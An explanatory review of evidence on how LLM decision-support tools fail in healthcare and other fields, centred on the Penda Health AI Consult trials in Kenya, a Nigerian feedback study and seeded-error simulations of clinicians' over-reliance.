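# How LLM decision support fails in real use: evidence from healthcare, customer service, finance and insurance

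## What is a decision-support failure, and how do we learn of one?

Decision support is software whose output a person or firm uses to make a decision. Hospitals, banks and insurers have relied on it for decades, mostly in the form of fixed rules and statistical scores. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of them have added large language models (LLMs), which they use to advise staff, draft letters, answer customers and sort cases by urgency (triage).

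An LLM is a program that produces text. Its developers train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on books, websites and other writing until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. They then train it further on example answers and ratings of answers so that it follows instructions. The finished model answers a question by adding one piece of text after another, without checking any sentence against a record. It can therefore produce a fabrication, often called a hallucination, which is a confident statement with no basis in fact or in the firm's documents. Many firms give the model their own policies or case notes along with the question, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

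An LLM's output can enter a decision as advice, a draft or a direct answer. With advice, a clinician types in symptoms and reads a suggested diagnosis, or a claims handler opens a list of files ranked by urgency. With a draft, the system writes the reply and an employee approves, edits or discards it, so the employee's job shifts from writing to checking. Both include human review, meaning that a person checks the output before it takes effect. When a chatbot answers a customer directly, for example about which refund to claim, no employee reviews the answer first. Only the customer can check it, and customers usually ask because they don't know the answer.

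### Three levels of failure

"Failure" can mean a wrong output, a wrong decision or harm. An output is wrong if it is false or unsafe, or if it leaves out something essential. A decision is wrong if someone acts, or fails to act, against the evidence they could have had. Harm is what then happens to a person or a firm, such as an injury, a delay, lost money or a refused service. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From Model Failure to System Harm*, trace this sequence in healthcare and stress that it can stop at any point.

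A wrong output need not lead to a wrong decision. The Guardian's *UK consumers warned over AI chatbots giving inaccurate financial advice* (2025) quoted a business owner in Wexford, Ireland, who asked ChatGPT about her self-employed tax and got answers based on an out-of-date code. She knew the subject and corrected ChatGPT at least three times, but she worried about people who lacked that knowledge.

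A wrong decision does not always end in harm. A nurse who follows bad advice and skips a malaria test has made a mistake even if the patient does not have malaria. In Kenyan clinics, reviewers found harmful LLM advice in 115 of 1,469 visits and traced 67 of those recommendations into the final notes. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure.

A failure can also begin after a correct output. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that correct recommendations can do damage if they send more patients to specialists than the specialists can see. Or a doctor may dismiss a correct warning and so make a wrong decision.

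### The two errors of reliance

That doctor's mistake is called over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers also use the term "automation bias" for over-reliance on an automated system.

Suppose staff handle N outputs, of which a share e is wrong. They accept a share m of the wrong ones and reject a share r of the right ones. Then:

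- wrong outputs accepted = N · e · m
- right outputs rejected = N · (1 − e) · r

In an invented example, an insurer's staff handle 10,000 drafts (N = 10,000). Of these, 4% are wrong (e = 0.04), which leaves 400 wrong drafts and 9,600 right ones. Staff accept 40% of the wrong drafts (m = 0.40), so 160 errors go out. They also reject 20% of the right drafts (r = 0.20), or 1,920. Under-reliance is twelve times as frequent as over-reliance here, but it may well be the smaller problem, because a discarded draft wastes a few minutes while a wrong letter may deprive a claimant of a payment. The two do equal harm in total only if one accepted error is twelve times as harmful as one discarded good draft.

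By the same formula, a more accurate model does not guarantee fewer mistakes. If the supplier halves the error rate to 2%, but staff check less carefully because they see fewer errors, and accept 80% of those errors, 160 still go out.

A firm cannot work out m from its acceptance rate. In the example, staff accept 7,840 of 10,000 drafts, or 78.4%. With the same 4% error rate, a team could reach that figure by catching every wrong draft and rejecting 18.3% of the right ones, or by catching no wrong drafts and rejecting 22.5% of the right ones. To tell these teams apart, someone has to check independently which drafts were wrong.

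The formula misses some behaviour. Counting acceptances does not separate people who relied on the system from people who already agreed with it, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking for the person's own answer before showing the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a multi-step design. But 20 of the 22 also used novices, so their results are a weak guide to how nurses or claims handlers behave. The formula also has no term for the error of omission, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes as failing to act because the system gave no prompt. In these cases, staff had no output to accept or reject. Finally, an employee who rejects a correct draft may write an equally good one, so only some of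 the 1,920 wasted outputs would become wrong decisions.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence from live use, meaning ordinary work with real patients, customers or claims, is field evidence. An offline test is any test of the system outside live use. The main sources differ in what they can establish:

| Kind of evidence | Live use? | Number of uses known? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
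| Randomised trial in live use | Yes | Yes | Whether the system changed outcomes |
| Before-and-after deployment study | Yes | Usually | Whether outcomes changed once the system arrived |
| Simulation with seeded errors | No | Yes | How often people accept wrong output |
| Legal ruling | Yes | Rarely | What happened in one case, and who is liable |
| Incident database | Mostly | No | That a kind of failure has occurred |

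A randomised trial assigns the system to patients or clinics by chance, so a difference in results too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the system. Such trials are scarce. One review cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of LLMs in medicine; 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Randomised studies also don't always test live use. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised evidence on LLM diagnostic support comes from vignettes (short written cases) or structured tasks. Trials can also miss rare harms. An injury that affects one patient in 20,000 will probably not occur in a trial of 10,000 patients.

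Before-and-after studies are easier to run because the firm only compares its records from the two periods, but a new rota, a flu season or a change in the law can produce the same shift as the system would. These studies are good at detecting slow change. For example, Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a prediction model (not an LLM) at the US Veterans Health Administration whose false alarms increased over the years. A related method is silent running, in which the system processes real cases but nobody sees or uses its output. This can measure e on real work, but not m or r.

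The most direct way to estimate m is a simulation with seeded errors, which researchers insert on purpose so that they know exactly which outputs are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one such study, though it used a mock image-reading system and no LLM. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The comparison is strong evidence that wrong advice leads even experts to make mistakes, but weak evidence of how often that happens in a hospital, where errors may be much rarer than 12 in 40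 and decisions affect real patients.

Other offline tests leave people out entirely. A benchmark, for instance, scores and compares models on a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that designers can make the questions more lifelike, but that no benchmark can reveal what people will do with the answers. Asking users for their opinion is not enough to find this out. In one study the paper discusses, health workers had a higher opinion of notes written with an LLM's help, but became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

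Legal rulings can contain details missing from other sources, because a court hears both sides and can order a firm to hand over documents it would never publish. A ruling can also decide who is liable for an error, as when a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's wrong answer about fares. But people sue only over losses large enough to justify the effort, many cases settle before a ruling, and judges don't need to know how many other customers got the right answer.

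### Incident databases

The two best-known public collections of AI failures both depend heavily on the news. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to admit. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents at the time of the study, and that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. A small group of readers therefore shapes much of what the database contains.

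The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a more automated monitor. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD explains that a news service groups articles into events, and LLMs then sort the events into incidents (which have led to harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news.

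The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. Among the latest were a forecast that superintelligent AI could wipe out asset values and an announcement of a data centre in orbit. The AI Incident Database also has borderline entries. One is the Guardian article quoted above, which is mainly about a test in which the consumer group Which? put 40 questions to several chatbots. This offline test was useful, but the chatbots' wrong answers misled no customer. Part of the trouble is that there was no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

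Even a perfect definition would not turn these counts into a failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues separate three quantities that a raw count mixes together, and their point fits in one line:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

If the count doubles, any of the three may have doubled. Their own estimates for consumer chatbots show how misleading a count alone can be. Between 2024 and 2025, US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations in which users sought support about self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of harmful responses per support-seeking conversation fell by almost half even as their number grew. These figures are rough and extrapolated largely from OpenAI's data, but for most decision-support systems there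 are no estimates even this good.

The number of times decision-support systems are used is unknown, and it is not obvious what counts as a use. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) sets out three options for healthcare: every output the system generates, every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, or every patient visit during which the system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same ten injuries could give a much lower rate per output than per visit.

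The share of harms that reach a database is just as unclear. Someone must notice the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the people who run the database must then find the report and judge it in scope. A chatbot's shocking reply to a customer can go through all these steps in a day. But a patient who gets slightly worse treatment, or a claimant who gives up after an incorrect letter, may never learn that an LLM was involved.

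Self-driving cars allow a direct check of how well an incident database tracks real events, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the official record had as many as 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The match is probably worse for decision support, because a wrong sentence in a letter is easier to overlook than a crash.

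Firms could fill the gap, but they rarely publish what goes wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in those filings. The filings are meant for investors, so a firm that left an incident out may still have reported it elsewhere. Companies that supplied the AI had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed it. That is a bad sign for decision support, because the clinic or bank using a system has often bought it from another company.

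McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the silence exists because a frank written account of what went wrong is just what an opposing lawyer would ask for in court. The law does little to offset this. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but they go to the authorities, not the public.

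The databases do provide a minimum count of failures and documented examples, which are enough to prove that a failure can happen and often to see how.

### Older software under the name of AI

Many cases that the press and the databases label "AI" do not involve an LLM. The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition covers credit scores and facial recognition as well as chatbots. The 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues sampled from go back to 2016, years before firms had LLMs to deploy.

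Rule-based programs, statistical models and LLMs fail in different ways. A rule-based program follows written instructions, so a bad rule produces the same mistake in every matching case, and an auditor can find the line responsible. A statistical model's score can be biased or out of date, but it is only a number. An LLM writes text, so it can invent a refund policy and may word it differently for the next customer.

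News reports often give too little detail to tell what kind of software was involved. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Posing as Humans Frustrate Consumers* classifies complaints about customer-service bots with "scripted, irrelevant replies" as an AI incident. Scripted replies suggest an older menu-driven program, but the entry does not confirm this, and its justification for the label is AI-generated. The best-known US lawsuits over algorithms that deny health claims concern predictive and rule-based tools rather than LLMs. Such cases are good evidence of how organisations misuse automated advice, but they cannot establish how often an LLM is wrong.

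## What happened when clinicians got LLM advice during consultations?

The fullest field evidence on LLM advice to clinicians comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree. In February 2024 Penda gave its officers AI Consult, a tool that sends the patient's record to an OpenAI model and shows the officer the model's advice. Researchers have studied how often officers used it, whether the advice was safe, whether officers made fewer errors and, in a randomised trial, whether patients had better outcomes.

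### How AI Consult works

Penda's earlier decision support gave fixed reminders for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that these reminders, together with other quality work, raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. However, they could not cover the range of cases an officer sees in a day. The first LLM version could, but officers had to request its advice. They clicked a button, chose a prompt (such as a short summary or a full consultation) and read the reply.

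In January 2025 Penda switched to a version that runs by itself:

1. The officer fills in the record as usual. Each time they finish typing in a key field (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and move on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name.
2. Standing instructions go with it. They include a summary of the relevant guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and examples of problems that deserve each colour.
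3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.
5. The officer decides what to do. If they change the record, the check runs again and may come back green.

Penda changed many details after testing the tool with officers. It first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early prompts also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for these and kept red alerts for more serious omissions, such as missing vital signs.

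### Good advice ignored, bad advice followed

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, followed the button version through its first eight months of live use in 2024. They name the model only as GPT-4. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits. In interviews, officers said they often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Any tool that people must choose to open has this weakness, because a confident officer can still be wrong. Some officers had also lost trust in the tool after it recommended drugs that Kenyan pharmacies don't stock, or classed a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

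Officers rated 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. A review of the same version showed that such ratings are a poor guide to safety. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which an officer had asked GPT-4o for a full consultation. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits but contained a fabrication or similar error in 3.4%. In one case GPT-4o took "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), most often because it recommended an unsuitable drug or omitted an important possible diagnosis. The reviewers classed 37 of these cases as major concerns and 78 as minor.

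Officers adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, or 58% of the time. They followed good advice much less often. When their first notes contained a risk and GPT-4o offered useful guidance, they reduced the risk in 118 visits and did not in 362, a success rate of about a quarter (the paper's own figure is 22%).

Officers seemed to follow bad advice more often than good, probably in part because of how the reviewers counted. When the researchers audited the 37 major cases, they found that most were omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who then left the record unchanged would count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas good advice counted as adopted only if the officer changed something. One reviewer also contributed 10 of the 37 cases. The 58% is therefore an unreliable estimate of over-reliance,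 while the 362 visits in which officers did not follow useful guidance are firmer evidence of under-reliance.

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, draw a harsher conclusion from the same data: "High average performance did not prevent tail harm; it obscured it." They are right that the 99% is weak evidence of safety, since advice can follow the guidelines in general and still include a dangerous drug. They are also right that officers did not reliably catch the failures. But the safety study reported the 7.8% in its abstract, where readers could easily see it, and two-thirds of the harmful recommendations were minor. They are also mainly criticizing a different use of LLMs, triage with little or no clinician involvement.

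Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice, but with only 67 cases, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 4%.

### Officers heeded alerts only after coaching

Officers got advice from the automatic version without requesting it, but they could still ignore it. Penda tested this version during real visits at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025, using GPT-4o. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the officers in each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so Korom and colleagues could see which ones those officers would have received. The two groups had 39,579 visits in total, slightly fewer than the 39,849 in the paper's abstract.

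In the first month, the pop-ups made almost no difference. Korom and colleagues counted a visit as "left in red" if the last response in any category was still red. That happened in 35–40% of visits at the start, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda checked the alerts and found most of them sound, so it looked for other reasons. Some officers wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect medicine. The system had also become very slow when many officers used it at once.

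Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and told officers to write their notes during the visit. It appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others. It also sent each officer their left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the rest.

Physicians who reviewed a sample of records also found that, in the main period from March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well. In the first month, officers with AI Consult made only 4% fewer treatment errors, with an interval from 11% fewer to 3% more.

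The improvement can't all be attributed to coaching, because Penda was also fixing the software and the prompts during the first month. The intervals for the two periods also overlap. Coaching didn't work for everyone either, as the officers who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end.

The 13% is a relative reduction. Korom and colleagues also report that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. These figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and still found them in about 50% of visits with it.

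Those ratings may not be reliable. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. They worked from the written record, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), which can make the same care look better. Officers with the tool also began to avoid triggering red alerts. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, but officers may partly have learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts from GPT-4o. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, also rated the visits, and its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, well above the physicians' figure. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because an LLM had helped to shape the notes. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

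AI Consult made no clear difference to whether patients said they felt better. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those treated by officers with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of treatment quality, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%).

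Penda's safety reports included two deaths that correct use of AI Consult might have prevented. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the system had produced several red alerts that were not shown to the officer. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died despite red alerts that recommended oxygen. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because the alerts did not display reliably in those early weeks. Some unheeded alerts may therefore reflect display failures rather than under-reliance.

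### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which began in all 16 clinics four days after that rollout ended. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult in live use from 22 April to 16 July 2025. AI Consult again ran on GPT-4o, in its May 2025 release. Neither the 9,691 patients nor the research assistants who phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit knew which group the patients were in.

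The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family physicians independently judged each reported case.

In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis compared with the other officers, 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan, and 1.68 times the odds of writing a comprehensive note. Each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance. The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, announced the trial under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

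The patients' results were less encouraging. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure with AI Consult were 0.77 times the odds without it (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial did not establish a benefit.

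The trial also did not establish that LLM assistance is safe, although Agweyu and colleagues call it "safe" in the abstract. Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but the researchers warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw odds ratio, calculated from the counts above, is 1.08, but the adjusted ratio is 0.77, on the other side of 1. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different treatment failure rates. The spread in this trial was very uneven. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without.

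Suppose that patients at Zimmerman were more likely to fail treatment, and that AI Consult cut failures by a quarter everywhere. The patient numbers in this table are real, but the failure rates are invented:

| Clinic | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 4% of 401 = 16.0 failures | 3% of 1,088 = 32.6 failures |
| Pipeline | 1% of 585 = 5.9 failures | 0.75% of 90 = 0.7 failures |
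| Both together | 21.9 of 986 (2.2%) | 33.3 of 1,178 (2.8%) |

AI Consult helps in both clinics but looks harmful in the combined figures, because most of its patients come from the higher-risk clinic. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's statistical model reduces the problem by allowing each clinic and each officer a different baseline risk, so it mostly compares similar patients.

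This could explain the actual reversal only if clinics with many AI Consult patients had more failures. That is plausible, since Korom and colleagues had found that error rates varied notably between the same clinics. Differences between officers could have had a similar effect. With only 196 failures among 103 officers, a few officers with unusually difficult patients could shift the raw figures.

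The adjusted estimate is the better one, and it was the trial's main analysis. It favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 results are not independent. Adjusting further for age, sex, diagnosis and other factors gave an estimate of 0.72, with an interval that also included 1 (0.50 to 1.03).

### One thousand red alerts

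A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts, the most serious warnings, and how officers responded to them. The panel rated 918 outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

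Only 82 outputs fell short of "safe and appropriate", so at least 634 of those 716 unjustified responses must have been failures to use good advice. Outright rejection was the smaller part of the problem. At least 289 of the unjustified responses were cases of partial adherence, even if the panel faulted every officer who ignored the advice and every officer who followed it fully. An officer might, for example, order the suggested test but keep the unnecessary antibiotic. A firm that records only whether staff accepted or rejected an output would miss partial adherence.

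The figures cover only visits in which GPT-4o detected a serious problem, so they are not failure rates for all consultations. The panel also relied on the records, and officers sometimes know things that are missing from the record or that the model overlooks. One officer in the earlier rollout complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. Some of the 716 responses, though probably not most, may have been better than they looked.

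### Why patients did no better

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and this limited it more than the event rate did. They partly attribute the lack of a clear result to an event rate "lower than anticipated", but the control group's failure rate was 2.0%, matching the 2% they had planned for. On their other assumptions, a trial would need well over 30,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%. For hospital admissions and deaths alone, the estimate was more than 100,000.

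A small benefit therefore remains quite possible. The trial's central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, within a range from 13 fewer to one more. If the trial's patients were typical, five fewer per 1,000 would mean about 2,000 fewer failures across Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

Under-reliance must have weakened any effect, because advice that officers ignore can't help patients. The trial added no incentives for officers to use AI Consult, whereas the earlier rollout had depended on coaching and peer comparison to get officers to heed alerts. A trial with the same coaching might have found a larger effect. But it might not have, because patients in the earlier rollout reported no clear improvement even though officers heeded more alerts and made fewer errors.

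Good existing care is a less convincing explanation, because Penda's own study found treatment errors in more than half of visits without AI Consult. Penda's regular audits and feedback to its officers may have left less to improve than in other clinics, but there was still plenty of room for better decisions. Outcomes had much less room to improve, because 98% of patients in the control group avoided treatment failure. Many primary care illnesses get better even after a poor prescription, and others get worse after a good one.

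Fourteen days was also too short to see the benefits of treating high blood pressure or diabetes, but the trial gives little reason to expect a delayed benefit for these conditions. Officers with AI Consult newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% in the other group. They started treatment in 17% of those newly diagnosed, compared with 24%. Both rates were lower with AI Consult, though the differences could be due to chance.

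The control group's exposure to AI Consult may also have narrowed the difference between the two groups. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other, and a software error briefly gave some of the control group access. Some control officers may have used the tool in the rollout that had just ended and kept the habits they learned, which would make the comparison understate its effect.

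Finally, the better decisions may have been partly due to better notes. The trial found little change in the specific treatments it checked. Among patients with a fever, officers with AI Consult used antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases, compared with 46% for officers without it, though the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult, while running the LLM cost 4 cents per patient.

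### Better notes or better care?

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this last explanation directly with 660 real patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The model was GPT-4, according to the project page, *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025). A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, read the LLM's feedback and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient from scratch and treated them. Neither the original nor the revised plan affected the patient's care, so the study was a realistic simulation rather than live use.

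The physicians later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. An error in the records system broke the blinding in the first weeks, so the researchers limited this comparison to the 491 later patients. Academic physicians who had never met the patients also reviewed a sample of the notes. For malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection, the researchers had laboratory tests as an independent check.

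The health workers liked the feedback and used it to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. The academic reviewers preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to the physicians' own plans. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infection. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

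In Kano, the LLM made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The main problem in Kenya was that officers ignored good advice, but following more of the advice in Kano would have done little good unless health workers could tell which parts to follow.

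The problem was partly that the LLM had only the information the health worker had recorded. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had noted, its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. An academic reviewer who reads the health worker's note has a similar limitation, because a plan can fit the recorded symptoms and still be wrong if nobody wrote down the patient's most important symptom.

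In both Penda studies, the evidence of better diagnoses and treatment plans came from physicians who read records. The Nigerian result means that such reviews alone are not enough to support a claim that an LLM has improved care. It does not prove that only the notes improved at Penda. The Nigerian health workers had different training, used a different tool and knew that their plans would not affect anyone's care. In ordinary work, they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. Agreement with one physician is also an imperfect measure of good care, since physicians can be wrong.

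### Other live studies and newer models

Few other researchers have tested LLM advice to clinicians in live use. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) reports an early-stage evaluation of AIFYA, a newborn-care tool, in routine use at two public health facilities in Kenya. Unlike the first version of AI Consult, AIFYA was built around national protocols. The evaluation was too small to establish whether the tool helps more newborns survive.

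Penda's published results come from GPT-4-generation models, which are now several generations old. The closest test of newer models used written cases instead of real consultations. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 vignettes. Newer models may give better advice, but about 92% of the reviewed red-alert advice in Penda's trial was already safe and appropriate. A better model could therefore fix at most the remaining 8%, and officers would still have to act on the rest of the advice.

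## Do professionals catch the errors an LLM puts in front of them?

Firms that use LLMs for drafts and advice usually name human review as their safeguard. AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and write the notes, and the standard reassurance, according to *One note in three* (2026), is that a clinician signs every note. Some financial regulators doubt that such review works. Most of the evidence on the question comes from simulations with deliberately planted errors.

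### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, with recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) that they could consult or ignore. Half the physicians had access to ChatGPT's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

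Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, their final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received advice with seeded errors scored 73.3%. The preprint reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the seeded errors.

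These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they got the top diagnosis right in only about 62% of the altered ones, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy on those cases by about 29 percentage points. The effect was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

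Over-reliance explains only part of that loss. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group without advice. If a physician would have missed a diagnosis alone but caught it with correct advice, that miss adds to the gap even if the physician ignored the wrong advice. Every physician had 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it did not fully protect them from wrong advice.

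GPT-4o's age matters less here than in most studies because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would give wrong advice less often, but physicians might not catch it more often. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later used the same design with ChatGPT-5.1 to test warning signals.

### Wrong drafts of patient messages

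The physicians in Qazi's study had to reach their own diagnosis. Someone reviewing a draft can more easily skip that work and send the answer as written. Many US hospitals now offer such drafts in their patient portals, the secure websites where patients write to their clinicians.

Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this work with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which were wrong. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors:

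- a misspelt medicine name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four AI-generated drafts that contained errors. On average, a physician missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians. Five noticed the error involving a child.

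Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed the error in each draft, so at least four edited the text but left the mistake in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would record these edited drafts as successful reviews.

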